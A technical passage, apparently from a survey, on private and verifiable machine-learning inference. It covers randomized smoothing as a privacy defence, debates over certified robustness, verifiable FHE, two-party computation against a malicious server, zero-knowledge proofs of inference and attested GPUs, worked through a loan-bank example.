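The same reasoning applies to a single attribute. If the applicant earns 65,000 and the radius corresponds to 10,000 of income, every income between 55,000 and 75,000 would have led to approval. An observer who knows everything else about her can't narrow her income further than that.

With Robust Privacy, Jin and colleagues address an observer who sees a shared screen or a log, or who infers the answer from what happens next. Robust Privacy doesn't hide anything from the server, which may see the whole record. A client worried about both needs Robust Privacy and a way to hide the record from the server.

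The theorem covers only the label, so a system can undo the protection by releasing more, such as the exact radius. If the bank answers "approve, and the nearest rejected income is 11,000 away", the observer knows that the applicant earns 61,000.

Abstentions cause a similar problem. Under Phoenix's MNIST settings, an image for which 90% of noisy copies get the same digit is truly robust at the radius of 0.34, and it passes the test about 86% of the time. For an image almost 0.34 away, the share of noisy copies that get that digit can be as low as 73%, and that image would almost never pass. An observer who sees only whether the system abstained could then tell the two images apart about 93% of the time, although both have the same majority digit. Always returning the majority digit would avoid this leak, but the answers would no longer come with a guarantee.

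### How much privacy smoothing adds

Jin and colleagues tested the idea on 100,000 medical insurance records with a model that predicts who is at high risk. Their attacker knows everything about a person except age, and tries different ages between 0 and 60 to see where the prediction changes. Without smoothing, the ages consistent with a "high risk" answer spanned a median of 23.5 years.

| | Median range of possible ages | Accuracy |
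|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 23.5 years | 100% |
| $\sigma = 0.6$, 5,000 copies | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| $\sigma = 1.0$, 1,000 copies | 28.4 years | 82.0% |
| $\sigma = 1.0$, 5,000 copies | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

An extra 6.5 years of uncertainty is a small gain given the loss of 16 percentage points of accuracy. Jin and colleagues note that the real gain may be larger, since their search ignored ages over 60. More copies improved both privacy and accuracy, but Phoenix could process only 128 copies on MNIST and 1,024 on Adult.

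The second experiment tested a model inversion attack, in which the attacker starts with an artificial image and adjusts it according to the model's answers until it resembles a person in the training set. The attack succeeded 73% of the time against a face classifier with 1,000 identities. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.05$ cut this to 21% and kept 98.4% accuracy, while $\sigma = 0.1$ cut it to 4% but lost more accuracy. The attack relies on seeing the label flip after small changes, and smoothing makes such flips rarer.

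For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained the classifier with differential privacy. This version was 97.3% accurate, and the attack still succeeded 44% of the time. But to keep the model usable, they added so little noise in training that the formal guarantee was meaningless, so this comparison is between two informal defences. The smoothed classifier returned a label for every query without checking whether it could certify the label. The drop to 4% is therefore a test result against one existing attack, like RobPI's figures.

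Robust Privacy doesn't stop a client from copying the model. In a third experiment, an attacker trained a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier using only the labels it returned. Smoothing made the copy worse, mostly because it made the original worse. Copying still works because it relies on the overall pattern across many queries, and each certificate hides only small details around one query.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

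In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. One reason, noted earlier, is that manipulated inputs can get certificates too. In an example from *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), a smoothed classifier mislabelled an altered photograph and certified a radius of 0.24 around it, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificate was valid because nearby images got the same wrong label, but a user who took a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy label would have trusted the wrong image. *Position* also argues that published certificates help attackers, that the usual distance measures don't match what people see as similar, that certification takes a lot of computation, and that the software can have security flaws.

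Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already answered some of this. They consider robustness to small changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Nobody can formally define which images look alike to a person, so a proof has to use a simpler measure of distance. For changes that are small by that measure, a certificate ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks, and a system can abstain whenever certification fails. They acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences.

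The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Mangal and colleagues defend a guarantee about small changes, while Cullen and colleagues object to presenting that guarantee as protection against attackers in general. A bank could accept both views by telling clients exactly which changes its certificate covers.

Encryption strengthens several of the objections. In an ordinary service, the certificate is one safeguard among several. The bank can compare a suspicious record with the client's history or ask for documents, and *Et Tu Certifications* notes that an input with a certified radius of zero would probably prompt a closer look. Under FHE, the bank can't see the record, the radius or the abstention, so it can't tell which inputs need a closer look.

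The bank also can't check whether live queries pass certification as often as it expected. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), networks that differ only in their random training seed can differ greatly in certified robustness, and one that beats the average on one test set may not on another. If the bank picked the network that did best in testing, far fewer live queries may pass than it expected. It would normally notice the extra abstentions, but under FHE only the clients see them.

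The objections about computation and software are also stronger under encryption, given Phoenix's running times and the extra approximations in CKKS. Even without encryption, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already found rounding failures like Murray's. Encryption does not change the mismatch between mathematical distance and human judgment.

Mangal and colleagues mention a common criticism of certificates, that they assume an unrealistically powerful attacker who controls every number in the input. The criticism is weaker for private inference, because a client who encrypts their own record does have that control, unlike someone who sticks a label on a road sign and can't fully control what a car's camera records.

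The bank can still use controls that don't require reading the queries. It can verify who its clients are, return only labels, and set a query budget, which Jin and colleagues recommend as a defense against copying. Copying the 20-feature model in the example takes about 200 queries, so a budget of 50 per client would stop one person but not four people who pool their answers.

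## Tying an encrypted answer to a certified model

Query budgets and identity checks protect the bank from its clients, who have less protection from the bank. Zero-knowledge proofs could protect them, but a prover has to know the data the proof is about, and under FHE the bank has only a ciphertext of the client's record. The bank therefore can't use PANDA or FairProof to certify its answer.

That leaves three ways to get a certificate. The bank can compute it under encryption, the bank and the client can compute it jointly, or someone can certify a property of the whole model that doesn't depend on the new client's record.

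| How the certificate arises | Systems |
|---|---|
| The bank computes it under encryption | Phoenix |
| The parties compute it jointly | SecureCROWN, Arc |
| Somebody certifies or measures the whole model | FairZK, Confidential-PROFITT, *Blind Justice*, PrivFair, AudiFair, OATH |

PANDA, Azkaban and FairProof avoid the problem by letting the bank see the record, which gives up private inference. A bank could still use PANDA in a private service if it certified a set of public reference records in advance, though these certificates would cover only part of the model's behavior. Clients could then check locally whether their own records fall inside one of the certified boxes around the reference records. Few records would, because with 20 features on a scale from 0 to 1 and a box that extends 0.01 in each direction, one box covers about $10^{-34}$ of all possible records.

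### What the client takes on trust

Suppose the bank runs Phoenix but wants to save computing time. It could run the network once, without noise, and return a 9 in the slot of the winning class. The client would decrypt this as a certified answer with 120 votes. The bank could also use a model that needs less computation. In *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service*, Riasi, Guajardo and Hoang (2024) call this the main weakness of encrypted inference, since nothing stops a server from applying low-quality weights to the client's ciphertext.

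Neither joint computation (SecureCROWN) nor a whole-model proof (FairZK) shows that the bank used the certified weights to answer the client.

A bank that breaks the protocol can also threaten the client's privacy. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) warn in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that a malicious server can recover the secret key by sending tampered answers and watching how the client reacts. In the toy scheme with the secret key 101, suppose the bank knows only that the key is an odd number between 64 and 128. It sends back plain even numbers instead of honest answers, and it can tell from the client's behaviour whether each one decrypted to 0 or 1, for instance because the client accepts a loan only after a 1.

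An even number decrypts to 0 if it is below the key, because it is its own remainder, and to 1 if it is just above the key, because the remainder is odd. If the bank sends 96, 112, 104, 100 and 102, the client gets 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The only key that fits is 101, and the bank can now use it to decrypt the record.

### Verifiable FHE

With verifiable FHE, the bank proves a statement about ciphertexts instead of records. If $c_{\text{in}}$ is the client's ciphertext, $c_{\text{out}}$ the bank's reply, and $C$ the published commitment, the statement is

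$$c_{\text{out}} = \text{Eval}(F_W, c_{\text{in}}) \quad \text{and} \quad C \text{ is a commitment to } W.$$

The bank has the weights $W$ and both ciphertexts, so it can write this proof without knowing what the ciphertexts contain. The client checks the proof before decrypting, which also blocks the attack on the key. The client needs to trust only the mathematics behind the encryption and the proof, and the software that implements them.

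The proof is difficult because it has to cover so much computation. Multiplying two encrypted numbers means multiplying polynomials with thousands of coefficients. In *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026) consider most general approaches too slow to deploy and limit themselves to multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector. According to a poster on this work, the prover needs only seconds at moderate sizes, and the proofs are 183 to 250 kilobytes.

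*Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles more general computations. For a circuit of about a million gates in 16 layers, its prover takes 6 to 12 minutes on one core and produces a 30-megabyte proof. The paper gives times of 2.3 and 9.3 hours for two earlier systems on circuits of about that size.

Phoenix's MNIST network needs about 25,000 multiplications per noisy copy, or 4 million for all 160 copies. At Lasagne's rate, proving those multiplications alone would take 23 to 47 minutes. The full proof would take longer, because this estimate leaves out the additions and the argmax, and the whole computation has a multiplicative depth of 53. Lasagne works with BGV and BFV, which compute exactly on integers, so a bank couldn't apply it to a CKKS program without further work. A proof of correct evaluation under CKKS would cover the polynomial network, which Kern and colleagues showed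 can fail outside its expected ranges.

Riasi and colleagues built vPIN, which combines encrypted queries with proofs for small image networks. It doesn't protect the model. They leave that to future work because clients could still copy the model from its answers.

### Two-party computation against a malicious bank

In the earlier secret-sharing example, a bank that added 5 to its last share turned 42 into 47 unnoticed. Protocols that guard against malicious parties commonly prevent this by attaching a tag to every share, much like OATH's tags, $M = K + \Delta \cdot x$. A bank that adds 5 to its share would also have to add $5\Delta$ to the tag to avoid detection, but only the client knows $\Delta$.

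Tags force the bank to keep using the weights it entered, but they don't ensure that it entered the right ones. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the server commit to its model first. The server proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches its advertised accuracy, and the two parties then run secure inference on that same model.

Conan protects against a malicious server but assumes that the client follows the protocol. This saves a lot of work because the client can check the server's steps without being checked itself. Chen and colleagues report communication and computation one to two orders of magnitude lower than with conventional protocols that protect against cheating by either party.

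RobPI makes the opposite assumption, with an honest server and malicious clients. The right choice depends on which side has more to gain from cheating. A regulator who worries about false fairness certificates would prefer Conan's assumption. A bank whose clients try to steal its model would object to it, and might insist on a protocol that stays secure if either side cheats.

Even full malicious security usually lets a cheating party learn the result and then stop the protocol before the other party does. If the bank learned each decision first, it could let approvals through but stop the protocol on rejections and blame a network failure. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) addresses this by adding a helper, but then the parties have to trust the helper too.

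### Proofs of inference

If the client is willing to show the record to the bank, the bank can run the prediction without encryption and prove that it used its committed weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, does this for language models. The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, Pogorelec reports. One graphics processor proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a client can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

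The client relies on both the cryptography and the code. The team verified the protocol with the proof assistant Lean, but the prover program has had only ordinary audits.

Solberg (2026), who built a competing system, reports in *Sable* that a FlashProve proof checks one token by default, the most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. These gaps matter for a long conversation but hardly matter for a loan decision, where the whole answer can be a single token, "approve" or "reject".

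A more general problem is that these proofs cover an integer version of the model, while providers normally serve a floating-point version. Solberg's integer version of a 32-billion-parameter model produces the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, so a certificate for one version may not hold for the other. A bank with a small network can avoid this by serving the integer version and certifying it with a method that accounts for rounding, such as Azkaban's. Another option is to prove the floating-point arithmetic directly. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) does this in double precision, but tests it only on standard datasets such as MNIST.

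*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the floating-point model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its computation. If a bank falsified half of the computation, a sample of 105 blocks would miss the falsified part with probability $2^{-105}$. Even if the bank redid the response $2^{64}$ times in search of a sample that missed it, the chance of success would be only about $2^{-41}$.

With that setting, though, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Song also excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done all the computation. These limits are reasonable if the worry is that a provider will save money by running a cheaper model. They don't suit a certificate, because a bank could run the certified network in full and then change the one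 number that decides the loan.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted with keys that the machine's operating system never holds. When the software starts, the chip signs a measurement of what it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes extending this to graphics processors. The client checks the signed reports from both chips, whose signatures trace back to the manufacturers, and the graphics processor releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

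The protected program can read both the record and the weights, which removes the structural problem. A bank could include CROWN in that program, along with a check that the weights match the published commitment. The client would then get a prediction and a certificate, neither of which the bank would see, without SecureCROWN's roughly 800-fold slowdown.

The hardware slows inference very little. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4% to 8% lower throughput for language models on H100 processors, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a similar slowdown, under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

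In return, the client has to trust the chip makers. Song says this includes trusting their root keys, their firmware and the chips' resistance to side channels, such as timing patterns that reveal what a program is doing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that recent designs have given up resistance to physical attacks for speed. That is a serious weakness if the bank, whom the client is worried about, keeps the machines in its own building, but it matters less if an independent cloud company runs them.

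Someone also has to establish which program the signed measurement identifies. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes auditors who compare the measurement with the fingerprints of published source code and keep public logs of what ran on each day. Without these checks, the chip's report can be accurate even though nobody has read the program the bank is running. Miller also describes a campaign in which researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. A marketplace for AI models then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only attested inference, but three providers are too few to support much of a conclusion about the technology.

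### A combined design for the loan bank

A bank could commit to its model, prove a fairness bound once, and then answer encrypted queries with a proof that it used the committed model. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the applicant's features. The example below uses one weight, 3, and one feature, 2, in the arithmetic modulo 23 from the Pedersen example.

**Commitment.** With the blinding number 5, the bank publishes $2^3 \cdot 3^5$, which is 12.

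**Fairness.** For a weighted sum, the gap between two groups' average scores is exactly $\langle w, \delta\rangle$, where $\delta$ lists the differences between the groups' average features. If the groups differ only in this feature, by 0.1, the gap is 0.3. The bank proves once, from its commitments, that the gap is below the regulator's limit. This model has no sigmoid, so it avoids the looseness of FairZK's bound, but the limit still applies to average scores, not approval rates.

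**Query.** The client's secret key is 4 and the public key is $2^4 = 16$. To encrypt the 2, the client picks 6 at random and sends two numbers, $2^6 = 18$ and $2^2 \cdot 16^6 = 16$. The bank cubes both numbers, which multiplies the hidden value by 3, and returns $18^3 = 13$ and $16^3 = 2$. The client divides the second number by the fourth power of the first and gets 18, which is $2^6$, so the score is 6.

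**Proof.** The bank must show that the exponent it used is the weight in its commitment. It picks the random numbers 4 and 2 and sends $2^4 \cdot 3^2 = 6$, along with the results of raising the client's two numbers to the fourth power, which are 4 and 9. The client replies with a random challenge, 2. The bank answers with 4 + 2·3 = 10 and 2 + 2·5 = 12, which reduces to 1 because exponents wrap at 11. The client then makes three comparisons, using the same 10 in each.

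| What the client checks | From the bank's answers | From the earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment | $2^{10} \cdot 3^1 = 13$ | $6 \cdot 12^2 = 13$ |
| First number of the reply | $18^{10} = 9$ | $4 \cdot 13^2 = 9$ |
| Second number of the reply | $16^{10} = 13$ | $9 \cdot 2^2 = 13$ |

If the bank had secretly used a weight of 4, its reply would have been 4 and 9. In the second comparison, the client would find that 9 doesn't equal $4 \cdot 4^2$, which is 18, and would reject the answer. The random 4 hides the true weight inside the 10, so the proof doesn't reveal it.

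*Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof system for this kind of calculation. It allows any formula in which no term multiplies two encrypted values, so it would cover a loan score with any number of features. It cannot compare the encrypted score with a cutoff, so the client would receive the score itself, which makes the model easy to copy.

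A neural network needs more, and here the parts don't yet fit together.

| Part of the design | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | Exists, for example in PANDA, FairZK and Conan |
| One-off fairness proof for a neural network | Exists in FairZK, but with scores too high to rule out any gap |
| Encrypted answers from a neural network | Exists in Phoenix and many other systems |
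| Proof that an encrypted answer is correct | Exists for weighted sums, matrix products, small image networks and exact integer circuits |
| The same proof for a CKKS network with an argmax | No working system among those described here |
| One commitment shared by the fairness proof and the encrypted answers | Not built |

Sharing one commitment is difficult because the systems use different commitment schemes and number formats. The bank would therefore have to make two commitments and prove that they contain the same weights, up to rounding. Otherwise it could put a fair model in one and its real model in the other.

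Conan is the existing work closest to the whole design. It already ties private answers to a committed model and proves that model's accuracy. Replacing the accuracy proof with a fairness proof looks like the shortest route to a working system. OATH covers a different part of the design. It can detect a switched model afterwards, but the bank in its setup reads every record.

A client may also want a certificate for their own record. Phoenix's smoothing could provide one inside verifiable FHE, but the bank would have to prove that it drew the noise properly. The bank could do this by generating the random seed jointly with the client, as OATH does for a model's random bits.

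A whole-model proof might achieve the same with much less work. The bank would prove once a limit on how fast one class's lead over another can fall as the input changes. A client who decrypts the lead could then calculate a certified radius, making the same allowance for approximation error as before. For a ReLU network, such a limit follows from the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which FairZK can already prove. However, the limit becomes very loose in deep networks, and the client has to see the logits.

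### How far the parts scale

Private inference can now run on language models, at the speeds given earlier for CKKS. *SecMoE* (2026) extends two-party computation to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but it is secure only against semi-honest parties. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses the privacy protocol itself to check which model ran. This was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one pass through Llama-2-7B, but its guarantees are weaker.

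Proofs of inference have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the 2024 system zkLLM to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Lagrange Labs, proved 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 in *DeepProve* (2026). Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 44 tokens per second.

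| System | Model | Speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per run | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 tokens per second | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 tokens per second | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | Yes |

The speeds aren't directly comparable because the hardware and text length differ, and FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion parameters per token. Solberg estimates that Sable's proofs would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so for now Sable suits open models and auditors.

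Some proofs also hide the model's architecture. When Guo and colleagues proved 64 runs of the image network VGG16 together, their prover was only 30% slower than that of the best scheme that reveals the architecture. Cong, Chow and colleagues hide the architecture in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (2025) by proving that a valid proof exists without revealing that proof. Their next system, in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (2026), avoids this extra proof and is faster for deep networks. They expect it to scale to a billion parameters.

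Other techniques make proofs faster by changing the model. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson) removes some of a network's weights before proving its predictions, which cuts proving time by 46% and accuracy by about one percentage point. A bank that did this would have to certify the thinned network, because a certificate for the original would not apply to it.

Formal certification works on much smaller models than proofs of inference do. PANDA's largest network has 2.9 million parameters, about 140,000 times fewer than the model FlashProve handles. Faster cryptography alone would not close this gap, because Zhong and colleagues could prove every claim that CROWN had certified. A proof of inference covers the computation on a single input and only gets longer as that computation grows. But a robustness certificate has to cover every input in a region, and its bounds get looser with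 each layer until they are too loose to prove anything.

With a large language model, a provider can therefore prove which model answered, but it has only test results to attach to that model, with no formal certificate of robustness or fairness. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators currently can't confirm that the provider serves the model they tested, and that a proof of inference would let them check this.
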